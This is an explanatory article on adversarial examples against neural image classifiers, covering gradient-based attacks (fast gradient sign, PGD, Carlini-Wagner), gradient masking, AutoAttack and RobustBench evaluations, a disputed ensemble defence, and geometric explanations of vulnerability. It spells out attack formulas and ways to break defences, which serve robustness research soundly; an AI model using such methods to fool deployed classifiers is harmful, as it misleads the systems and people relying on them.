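# Adversarial robustness of neural classifiers, and whether robustness is a marker of general intelligence

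## Adversarial examples and the terms used to describe them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gives the wrong answer while a person would still give the right one. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which tested GoogLeNet, then one of the strongest image classifiers, on a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers added a faint pattern of calculated noise, it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reprints the example with both figures.

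The two pictures look the same. Goodfellow explains in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that he and his co-authors changed the 32-bit numbers that enter the network by amounts too small to alter the published 8-bit image.

GoogLeNet's answer of "gibbon" is strange because the picture looked no more like a gibbon to any human observer, yet the network's confidence in that label ended far above the 57.7% it had given the true one. It is not very strange that a label held with 57.7% confidence could change, and mistakes by GoogLeNet are unsurprising. Codewords' *Neural networks are magical* reports that the correct label was among its five best guesses 94% of the time, but *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) reports that its single best guess was wrong for 31.3% of images.

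### What a classifier computes

A classifier receives a colour image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The classifier is a function that takes this list and returns one score for each possible class. A last step turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, which researchers treat as probabilities. The class with the largest probability is the label, and that probability is called the "confidence". Nothing in the classifier's construction guarantees that answers given with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time.

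A classifier computes its output from the input using weights, often millions of adjustable numbers, and training consists of finding good values for them. Training requires a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the output is on one example. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, so it is 0.55 at a probability of 0.577 and 4.6 at 0.01. The training algorithm calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight (the gradient with respect to the weights). It then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times for many images.

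An attacker can run the same calculation but hold the weights fixed and vary the image. The input gradient has one entry for each pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Backpropagation, which computes the gradients used in training, also computes this one efficiently. For the panda, Goodfellow and his co-authors used only the sign of each entry, moving the corresponding pixel value by 0.007 in the direction that raised the loss. They named this the fast gradient sign method.

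### Two datasets and the size of a change

Most of the research uses two collections of labelled images. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including frogs, ships and trucks, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. ImageNet is much larger and harder. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016) reports that it has more than 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, as specific as "sea snake" and "vase". It became the standard test of object recognition through an annual competition that began in 2010 and drew more than fifty institutions, according to its organisers, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014).

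The change that an attacker adds to an image is the perturbation, itself a list of numbers, one for each pixel value. To say how large it is, one needs a norm, and two are in common use:

- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|. It ignores how many values change.
- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²). Many small changes add up in it, and so does one big one.

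The perturbation budget, written epsilon, is the largest perturbation an attacker may use, measured in the stated norm. For CIFAR-10, the usual budget is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm. Computers store each colour value in an image as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1, so 8/255 (about 0.031) means eight steps of brightness. A 32 by 32 colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and the attacker may change each one independently by up to eight steps in either direction. A value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128, which makes 17 possibilities. An image with no values close to 0 or 255 therefore has 17³⁰⁷² versions within the budget, a number nearly 3,800 digits long.

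If every value changes by the full eight steps, the perturbation has an L2 length of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. The usual L2 budget for the same images is 0.5, which allows only 2.3 steps per value if the change is spread evenly, but 127 steps, half the range, if only one value changes. Each budget therefore allows some perturbations that the other forbids, so a robustness figure means little without its norm and epsilon.

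These budgets are a proxy for the condition that a person would still give the right answer. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) took them from earlier work, where researchers had chosen them so that the true label should stay the same for any image within the budget. For ImageNet the L-infinity budget is half as large, 4/255. The proxy is rough, because shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes the values along sharp edges by far more than eight steps, though nobody would call it a different picture. Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small perturbations of this kind as necessary but not sufficient.

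### Threat models, clean accuracy and robust accuracy

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows and which changes are allowed. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute the input gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights and must rely on the model's outputs or on another model that behaves like it. Croce and colleagues assume a white-box attacker, which is harder to defend against.

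Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. Robust accuracy is very hard to measure because nobody can try every version of an image within the budget. Croce and colleagues note that calculating it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer (no efficient method is known, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists). In practice, researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly under all of them. A better attack might have caused errors on some of these images, so the published figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

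The last row of RobustBench, the public leaderboard that grew out of this work, lists a WideResNet-28-10, a 28-layer convolutional network trained in the ordinary way. On CIFAR-10, it has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0% at 8/255. For practically every picture that the network labels correctly, the attacks found a version within eight steps that it labels incorrectly. The measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, so the true value must also be practically zero.

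The same network also scores 0.00% under the L2 budget of 0.5, in an older copy of the RobustBench table. RobustBench lists its accuracy as 73.46% on pictures with common corruptions, which imitate the damage that images suffer in ordinary use. These corruptions are often plain to see, while adversarial perturbations at these budgets mostly are not, but nobody selects a corruption to suit the picture and the network. A classifier can do tolerably on corrupted pictures and still have no robust accuracy, because accuracy on corrupted pictures is an average over many kinds and degrees of damage, while robust accuracy measures the worst case for each picture.

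### What Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013

Deliberate attacks on classifiers predate the term "adversarial examples". Goodfellow (2016) begins a timeline of the subject with work by Dalvi in 2004 on getting past spam filters and places an attack on neural networks by Biggio in 2013. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) added the finding that imperceptible changes could fool a leading image classifier, and it introduced the term. Goodfellow (2018), one of those colleagues, recalls coining it. He prefers a broad definition that includes any input an attacker designed to cause a mistake, however large the change, but he concedes that the field has no standard definition. Budgets such as 8/255 are meant to capture a narrower sense, in which the change is small and a person would still classify the input the same way.

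Szegedy and colleagues posed the attack as an optimisation problem. Given an image x and a wrong label l, the task is to find the perturbation r with the smallest L2 norm such that the network assigns l to x + r and all pixel values stay in the valid range. (Later benchmarks instead limit the size of the change and test whether any change within that limit produces a wrong label.) Solving this exactly is infeasible for a neural network, so Szegedy and colleagues approximated the solution. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original by eye. With AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet, they altered randomly chosen pictures so that the network classified all of them as "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two brightness steps.

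Random noise reduces a classifier's accuracy much less than adversarial perturbations do. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits barely legible, and the classifier still got 51% of them right. Perturbations of about 0.06, calculated for that classifier, reduced its accuracy to zero.

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether each network's weak spots are accidents of its random starting values or of the particular images it saw in training. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained network A and a network of different dimensions on the first half, and a network with A's dimensions on the second. They then made perturbations for A alone and gave the altered test digits to the other two networks. A perturbation's success against a model it wasn't made for is called transfer.

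| Change to the test digits (standard deviation) | Errors of a different network, same training half | Errors of a network like A, other training half |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest perturbation that fools A (0.062) | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise (0.06) | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| A's perturbation, enlarged (0.1) | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise (0.1) | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Popular accounts often report that the same perturbation also fools a separately trained network, and the last column shows how often it does. That network mislabels 2.1% of the unaltered test digits and 2.4% of digits with random noise of about 0.06. The perturbation raises its error rate to 5.9% at the smallest size that defeats A, which is a modest increase. When the perturbation is enlarged by a little over half, it fools the network 43% of the time, while random noise of equal size still has almost no effect. These were small networks on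 an easy task, so the percentages should not be applied to other networks or tasks. But the two networks share weak directions despite having no training images in common, which cannot be explained by the theory that these weaknesses are accidents particular to each network.

Goodfellow points out that an attacker without access to a model can exploit transfer by training a substitute for the same task, making adversarial examples against the substitute, and using them on the real target. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore protects it less than it might seem to.

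### Three separate questions

Szegedy and colleagues could not explain how a network that labels new pictures so well can also fail on pictures very close to nearly all of them. They guessed that adversarial examples are extremely improbable but densely spread, as the rational numbers are among the reals, and they admitted that they did not understand this deeply. Researchers have proposed explanations based on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces and on the kinds of pattern that networks pick up.

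The drawbacks of removing the weakness are a separate question from its cause. The leading entry on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 73.71% at the perturbation budget that reduces an ordinary network's accuracy to zero, and a clean accuracy of 93.68%, but its training used 300 million additional synthetic images. Most defended models also lose clean accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 184 defended models with ordinary models of the same or a closely related architecture and found average losses of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the budget. Engineers might reduce these drawbacks without settling what causes the weakness, and finding the correct explanation might not help reduce them.

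A further question is whether this weakness is evidence about general intelligence, which here means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. Goodfellow and colleagues thought early on that classifiers had not learned "the true underlying concepts" behind the labels and had built a "Potemkin village" that holds up only on natural data. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, slides for a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a less dramatic explanation. Training rewards correct labels on pictures like those in the training set but does not constrain what the network does in the wide gaps between them, so on this view the network does what its designers built it to do. People do better in those gaps, and Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential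 misalignment*, still judge neural networks to be far less robust than human vision. But a WideResNet that sorts small pictures into ten classes is not a candidate for general intelligence, so its 0% score can bear on the question only indirectly, as evidence about what this way of learning produces.

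## How attacks find a perturbation and how robustness is measured

An attack is a search for the worst picture inside the perturbation budget. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it as a constrained maximisation:

maximise L(f(z), y) over z, subject to ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ zᵢ ≤ 1 for every i

Here x is the original picture, y its correct label, f the classifier, z the altered picture and L a loss. The attacker wants f to predict a wrong label, but the predicted label stays the same under almost every tiny change to the picture and then switches abruptly. Its gradient is therefore zero nearly everywhere and can't guide a search. The loss varies more smoothly and is usually high where the label is wrong, so attackers maximise the loss and then check the label. A high loss does not always coincide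 with a wrong label, and some false claims of robustness result from this mismatch.

### From one step to many

The fast gradient sign method, which produced the panda that GoogLeNet labelled "gibbon", takes a single step of the full budget:

z = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

If the loss were a linear function of the picture, no attack with the same L-infinity limit ε could raise it more than the fast gradient sign method does. Changing value i by δᵢ would add gᵢδᵢ to the loss, where gᵢ is the gradient entry for that value. Since no δᵢ may exceed ε in size, the sum is largest when each δᵢ equals ε with the sign of gᵢ, and the loss then rises by ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|). Real losses are not linear, so the gradient at the original picture can be a poor guide by the end of the step. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, stress that the method was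 designed for speed and that its perturbations are not the smallest possible.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and computes the gradient afresh after each one. As Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe it, the search starts from a random picture within the budget and repeats one update:

zₖ₊₁ = Proj(zₖ + α · sign(∇L(f(zₖ), y)))

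The step size is α, and Proj returns the picture to the allowed set. In the L-infinity norm, this projection is clipping. Suppose a pixel's original value is 120, the budget is eight brightness levels and α is two. Four upward steps raise the value to 128. A fifth would raise it to 130, but the projection returns it to 128, where it stays until the gradient for that pixel changes sign. In the L2 norm, the update follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation whenever it grows longer than ε. The method is called projected gradient descent, although the attack increases the loss. The search can get stuck at a local maximum, so careful testers run it from several random starts and count a success if any run produces a wrong label.

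### Minimising the perturbation instead

PGD fixes the size of the change and looks for the highest loss. Carlini and Wagner keep the older aim of Szegedy and colleagues, the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t, but put it in a form that is easier to search:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · h(x + δ), with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

h(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, 0)

Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of class i, the raw score before the classifier converts scores into probabilities. The penalty h falls to zero as soon as no other class outscores t. If the constant c is too small, the perturbation stays too small to change the label. If c is too large, the search puts too much weight on changing the label and ends with a needlessly large perturbation. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works, using 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps in each. They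 compared seven versions of the penalty and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. The worst was the cross-entropy loss, the negative log-probability used in training, which earlier researchers had favoured.

For each picture, the attack gives the distance to the nearest error it could find. The robust accuracy at ε is the share of pictures whose distance exceeds ε.

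Carlini and Wagner developed this attack to test defensive distillation, one of the most promising defences of the time. Its designers trained a network, recorded the probability it gave each class, and trained a second network of the same design on those probabilities instead of the plain labels. Existing attacks had succeeded 95% of the time on ordinary networks and 0.5% of the time on distilled ones, but the new attacks succeeded on every picture.

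### Why a failed attack proves little

*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports that distillation inflates the logits, which hides adversarial examples from the attack without removing them. When the correct class leads by a very large margin, its probability is so close to one that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, and the attack has no direction in which to change the image. Dividing all the logits by a constant restores the gradient without changing any label. With that correction and two other minor changes, a standard attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of handwritten digits while changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

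Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes gradients useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples. A failed search may mean that no adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget or that the search missed one, and the measured robust accuracy is the same in both cases. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that a defender has to show that no attack can work, while an attacker needs only one that does.

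Athalye and his co-authors examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine claimed white-box robustness but did not prove it. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. The researchers' attacks broke six of these completely, cutting accuracy to between 0% and 9% when each defence was used alone, and one partially, cutting accuracy to 55%. The other two defences used adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed pictures. One of them, by Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, and the attacks did not invalidate its original claims.

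Athalye and colleagues used a different remedy for each cause of the masking. Some defences passed the picture through an operation with no usable derivative, such as a step that cleans up noise. They ran that operation as usual when computing the label, but treated it as if it left the picture unchanged when computing the gradient. This approximation is crude but good enough over many steps. Other defences altered each picture at random before classifying it, which made a single gradient mostly noise, so they averaged the gradient over many random draws. A few defences ran the picture through a long chain of computations in which gradients vanished or exploded, so they rewrote the search in terms of different variables.

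They also listed symptoms of masking that a tester can check: a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, a black-box attack beats a white-box attack, random guessing finds adversarial examples where gradients find none, or a much larger budget barely helps. The clearest symptom is an attack that fails even with no limit on the perturbation, since an attacker who can change any picture into any other should always succeed. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports a network that kept 16% accuracy under one many-step attack with such an unlimited budget (255/255). Masking can also arise without unusual components. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong masking in fully differentiable networks.

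After 2018, most designers began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which are built for a particular defence, but these tests often missed weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had come with adaptive tests, and substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen. The designers of twelve accepted the results, and the designers of the other did not reply. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without fitting it to their own. Others had maximised a loss that could be highest at an input the classifier still labelled correctly, so even a perfect search could fail. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers and needed no new techniques.

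### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. That leaves a practical difficulty, because designers publish far more defences than a few specialists can take apart by hand. Croce and Hein's answer was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune, which they offered as the minimum test for any new defence:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss is a version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when too few recent steps have raised the loss, and then continues from the best picture so far.
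- Auto-PGD with a ratio loss uses the same search, but maximises −(z_y − z_b)/(z₁ − z₃). Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, z_b the best logit among the wrong classes, and z₁ and z₃ the highest and third-highest logits overall. Multiplying all logits by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so inflated logits cannot mask the gradient. (AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.)
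- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, as Carlini and Wagner's attack does.
- Square Attack is a black-box attack. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

A picture counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the attacks on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For 48 of them, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 of those the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. The table shows four of their CIFAR-10 results, for defences by Madry et al., Xiao et al., Chan et al. and Pang et al. The budget is 8/255, except for Xiao et al.'s model, where it is 0.031, which is nearly equal.

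| Defence | Clean accuracy | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, ratio loss | FAB | Square | All four | Original claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Xiao | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| Chan | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| Pang | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |

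The cross-entropy attack alone left Pang's model with 89.48% accuracy, well above the best entry on today's RobustBench leaderboard, but the same search with another loss reduced its accuracy to zero. On Xiao's model, FAB had no effect, and the attack that uses no gradients did best. Xiao's defence keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the picture make the predictions jump and the gradient carries little information. On Madry's adversarially trained network, the results of the three gradient-based attacks are within half a percentage point of each other, and the accuracy originally claimed was only three points too high.

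RobustBench, which Bunzel calls the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness, applies AutoAttack to the models that designers submit. Its founding paper excludes three kinds of classifier on which standard attacks tend to fail for reasons other than robustness: those whose gradients are generally zero, those that use randomness when they classify, and those that run an optimisation loop for each picture. Designers must publish a paper on their method and share the model's weights with the organisers, who repeat the evaluation. An entry without weights can appear temporarily, labelled "unverified".

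The score is still an upper bound, and for Xiao's model it was a loose one. The model's designers reported 52.4%, and AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one and reached 7.4%. Because of this case, AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack brings the score more than 0.2 points below the result of the gradient-based attacks, and the leaderboard records the lowest accuracy anyone has achieved against each model. Mathematical proofs of robustness give a lower bound, but RobustBench leaves these bounds out because they are often far below the true value.

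Robust accuracy also records only whether an attack succeeded by its last step. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of PGD on 3,000 pictures of clothing per model, for an ordinary network and adversarially trained ones. The rise of the loss and the steadiness of the gradient looked much alike in adversarially trained networks whose robust accuracies differed substantially. The number of steps before the first wrong label distinguished these networks better. The study covers one small type of network on an easy dataset, and Durgule offers the step count as a supplement to the usual scores. The results give no reason to interpret those scores differently, but they are a reason to distrust smooth loss curves as evidence of robustness.

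### The multi-scale ensemble defence

In August 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan of Google DeepMind reported in *Ensemble everything everywhere* robust accuracies close to the best on record without any adversarial training. Their defence has three parts. First, the classifier receives each picture as a stack of four copies, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, each with random noise, a random shift and small changes of contrast and colour. They took this idea from the small involuntary eye movements that constantly shift the image on the retina. Second, extra classifiers predict a label from many of the network's intermediate layers, because a perturbation that changes the last layer's prediction from "dog" to "car" often leaves the earlier layers' predictions at "dog". Third, a rule named CrossMax combines these predictions. It subtracts each layer's maximum score from that layer's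 scores, then subtracts each class's maximum from that class's scores, and takes about the third-highest score for each class, so that one layer with an extreme score cannot decide the outcome.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, under AutoAttack at 8/255. Light adversarial training raised these to 78% and 51%. As further evidence, they altered a picture to raise the score of some class, and the result looked to people like a member of that class, whereas the same procedure on an ordinary network produces something like static. They conjectured that a model whose adversarial perturbations look meaningful will also be robust.

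In November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr answered with *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, which reported that their attack had reduced the defence's accuracy to nearly zero. This time the attack was faulty, because of an error in its code that Fort (2025) describes in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round clipped its changes to within 8/255 of its starting picture. But that picture was the previous round's output, so the changes added up to about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three, and could in principle reach 160/255. Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged the error in December.

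The corrected report, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, adds the results of a second team that had been attacking the defence independently. The researchers trained the defence with Fort and Lakshminarayanan's published code and strengthened their attack in stages, each of which keeps the additions of the one before:

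| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Perturbations computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Further averaging and steps, and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result of the two teams' attacks combined | 10.9% | 13.6% |

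The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from attacking a copy of the model that takes a plain average of the layers' predictions instead of using CrossMax. Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations on this copy, where gradients are informative, and tested the altered pictures on the real defence. If CrossMax had made the network robust, these pictures should have failed to fool it. They mostly succeeded, so CrossMax had been masking the gradients. To check the original evaluation, Zhang and colleagues also rebuilt the last layer so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one only 60% of the time.

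These figures come from 100 test pictures, so each could be off by several points, but very unlikely by fifty. The more serious limitation is that the re-evaluation did not cover the larger models behind the 72% and 78% claims, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released them. Against his own correctly bounded attack, Fort reports that a stronger version has a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100, which would still be well below 48%.

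Fort also objects to how testers count successes. He showed a lecture audience two pictures that his attack had altered within the budget. Most of the audience said that the picture of a house showed a road and that the picture of the sea showed a mountain. If people change their answer too, the picture is not an adversarial example in the sense used here, and it should not count against the model. But the audience saw only two pictures and had to choose from a short list of labels. Zhang and colleagues looked through their own adversarial examples and found that some perturbations had a recognisable shape and others had none, which suggests that Fort's objection could explain part of the drop from 62% to 11%, but not most of it. There is also evidence against the conjecture that meaningful-looking perturbations imply robustness. Attacks on many robust models do produce such perturbations,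 but so do attacks on this model and on an earlier defence named ME-Net, both of which have little robustness.

### Carlini's lessons from a decade of broken defences

Nicholas Carlini, who took part in most of the re-evaluations above, presented their lessons to researchers in another field in an undated talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He found the record puzzling because image classifiers ought to be easy to test. Anyone who can train a network can attack it with the same gradient calculation, a method that can't find bugs in an ordinary program. He also claimed that gradient descent is basically the only way to make adversarial examples, but Square Attack's result on Xiao's model shows that this is an overstatement.

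His example was a defence from a leading computer-security conference, with a clean accuracy of 92%. When Carlini ran the designers' own attack on part of the test set, the accuracy rose to 100%. An attack should lower accuracy, so this one was clearly broken, and the designers had offered an explanation for the increase in their paper. Carlini changed one character in the code, which reversed the attack's direction, and the accuracy fell to 5%.

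He counted more than nine thousand papers on adversarial examples in ten years and saw very limited progress. Even in the best work, he noted, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had levelled off in the four years after AutoAttack appeared. The leaderboard supports this, with its best entry rising only from 66.56% in 2021 to 73.71% now. He conceded that the field might have chosen too hard a problem, since it assumes an attacker who knows every weight and can change any pixel.

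The remedies for such mistakes are mostly a matter of care. Zhang and colleagues broke the multi-scale defence using only known techniques, and they blame designers who stop attacking their own work too early. They also criticise attackers. After their own mistake, they began saving the altered pictures to disk and checking them against the originals with a separate program, which would have caught the error in the first version immediately.

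Carlini, speaking to people who work on keeping language models from doing harm, expected their evaluations to be harder than his. A classifier's label is either right or wrong, but nobody has a formula for whether a language model's reply contains instructions for building a bomb. He said he could judge a new defence for image classifiers in two days, but doubted that anyone could judge one for a language model that quickly.

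## Explanations from high-dimensional geometry

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Distances and volumes behave very differently there than in three dimensions, and several explanations of adversarial examples rely on this difference. In the oldest, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are fragile because they behave too much like a weighted sum of their inputs. A year earlier, Szegedy and colleagues had suspected that networks are too irregular instead.

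### The linear explanation

Suppose a classifier computes the score w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. As in the fast gradient sign method, the attacker moves every value by the full budget ε, with the sign of its weight. With weights of average size m, the score then changes by εmn. For 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.1 and a budget of 8/255, that is

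(8/255) × 0.1 × 3,072 ≈ 9.6

If the signs are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change is εm√n, or about 0.17, smaller by a factor of √3,072 ≈ 55.

If the score is the logarithm of the odds in favour of "cat", a picture that the classifier calls a cat with 99% confidence has a score of 4.6. Random changes of eight brightness steps leave the confidence at about 99%, but aligned changes of the same size reduce it to 0.6%.

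Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that although networks are not linear, designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. As evidence that this near-linearity makes networks vulnerable, they showed that a single gradient step fooled many of them. As they moved a picture further along the attack direction, the class scores changed in nearly straight stretches and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range, which does not fit the idea that adversarial examples are scattered like the rational numbers. Training on random noise hardly helped, as expected if the effects of random noise largely cancel out. The network still mislabelled 86% to 90% of adversarial digits, compared with 89.4% without the noise.

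The linear explanation also accounts for some of the transfer of adversarial examples between models. If networks trained on one task all resemble the same linear classifier, perturbations in the same directions should fool them. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a deep network and tested them on a linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for the deep network and an RBF network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point.

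Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found the argument from dimension unconvincing because the score also grows with the number of inputs. They trained linear classifiers to tell threes from sevens at 28 by 28 pixels and at 200 by 200, about 50 times as many inputs. Fooling the classifiers on 99% of the digits took an L2 perturbation of 4.6 at the smaller size and 31 at the larger, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

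*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a formula that helps settle this disagreement. The L2 distance from a picture to the boundary of a linear classifier is |w·x|/‖w‖, so a small perturbation is enough when the score is small compared with the length of the weight vector. In the example above, suppose every value in the picture has magnitude 0.5. If the signs of the values match those of the weights, the score is about 154, and a change of 9.6 makes little difference. If the signs are unrelated to those of the weights, the score is typically about 2.8, and the same change can reverse its sign. High dimension therefore makes a classifier vulnerable to small perturbations only when the classifier relies on a weak overall match between the picture and its weights.

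Tanay and Griffin also showed that linear behaviour in many dimensions is not enough to produce adversarial examples. They built images of 10,000 pixels, with random noise in the left half and either solid black or solid white in the right half. A linear classifier learned to ignore the noise and separated the classes perfectly. To change its answer, an attacker has to turn the black half at least mid-grey, and a person would also place the resulting image between the classes.

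The linear explanation may not describe real networks very well either. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are less linear along the direction of a gradient-sign attack than along random directions, and that training against attacks tends to make them more linear. This is evidence against the claim that networks are "too linear", but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that many tiny changes add up, because a function made of many short linear pieces can still rise steadily.

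### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that a boundary can lie very close to the data and still separate the classes just as well. Ordinary pictures vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Suppose the classes differ along a direction b, and let z be a direction in which the pictures barely vary. A boundary perpendicular to b is at distance 1 from a picture one unit along b. If the boundary tilts towards z by an angle θ, that distance shrinks to cos θ, but nearly all the pictures stay on the same side of the boundary because they vary so little along z.

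In their numerical example, the variance is 1 along the first direction and one millionth along the second. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the labels of only 0.2% of the pictures. A picture one unit from the centre is 0.99 from the boundary before the tilt and 0.16 from it afterwards. The shortest attack moves the picture mostly along z, where a problem would not have shown up in either the training set or the test set.

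Tanay and Griffin found that the tilt of a linear classifier's boundary depends on regularisation, a penalty that discourages the classifier from fitting its training data too closely. With too little regularisation, the boundary tilted to fit individual training pictures. Proper regularisation avoided the strongest adversarial examples. This remedy does not carry over easily to deep networks, where Goodfellow and colleagues had found that common forms of regularisation did not significantly reduce vulnerability. A tilt can also improve clean accuracy, because a direction of low variance may carry real information about the label (a non-robust feature, in later terminology). In that case, nothing in ordinary training opposes the tilt.

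### Concentration of measure

Both explanations blame the particular boundary that training finds. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, asked whether any boundary at all could do better. Their simplest result concerns pictures that lie on the surface of a unit sphere in n dimensions. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere, and draw a random picture from that class. The probability that the classifier mislabels it, or that a point with another label lies within a distance ε along the surface, is at least

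1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

V is the class's highest density relative to a uniform distribution over the sphere. The proof starts with the points that have other labels, which cover at least half of the sphere. Among all sets that large, a half-sphere covers the least area after being extended by ε in every direction. Even the extended half-sphere covers almost the whole sphere, because in high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's area lies close to its equator.

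For n = 3,072, ε = 0.1 and an evenly spread class (V = 1), the exponent is about −15.4 and the bound is 1 − 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. At most one image in seven million is therefore safe from a shift of 0.1, even though opposite points on the sphere are 3.14 apart. On an ordinary globe, extending a hemisphere by 0.1 would cover only another 5% of the surface.

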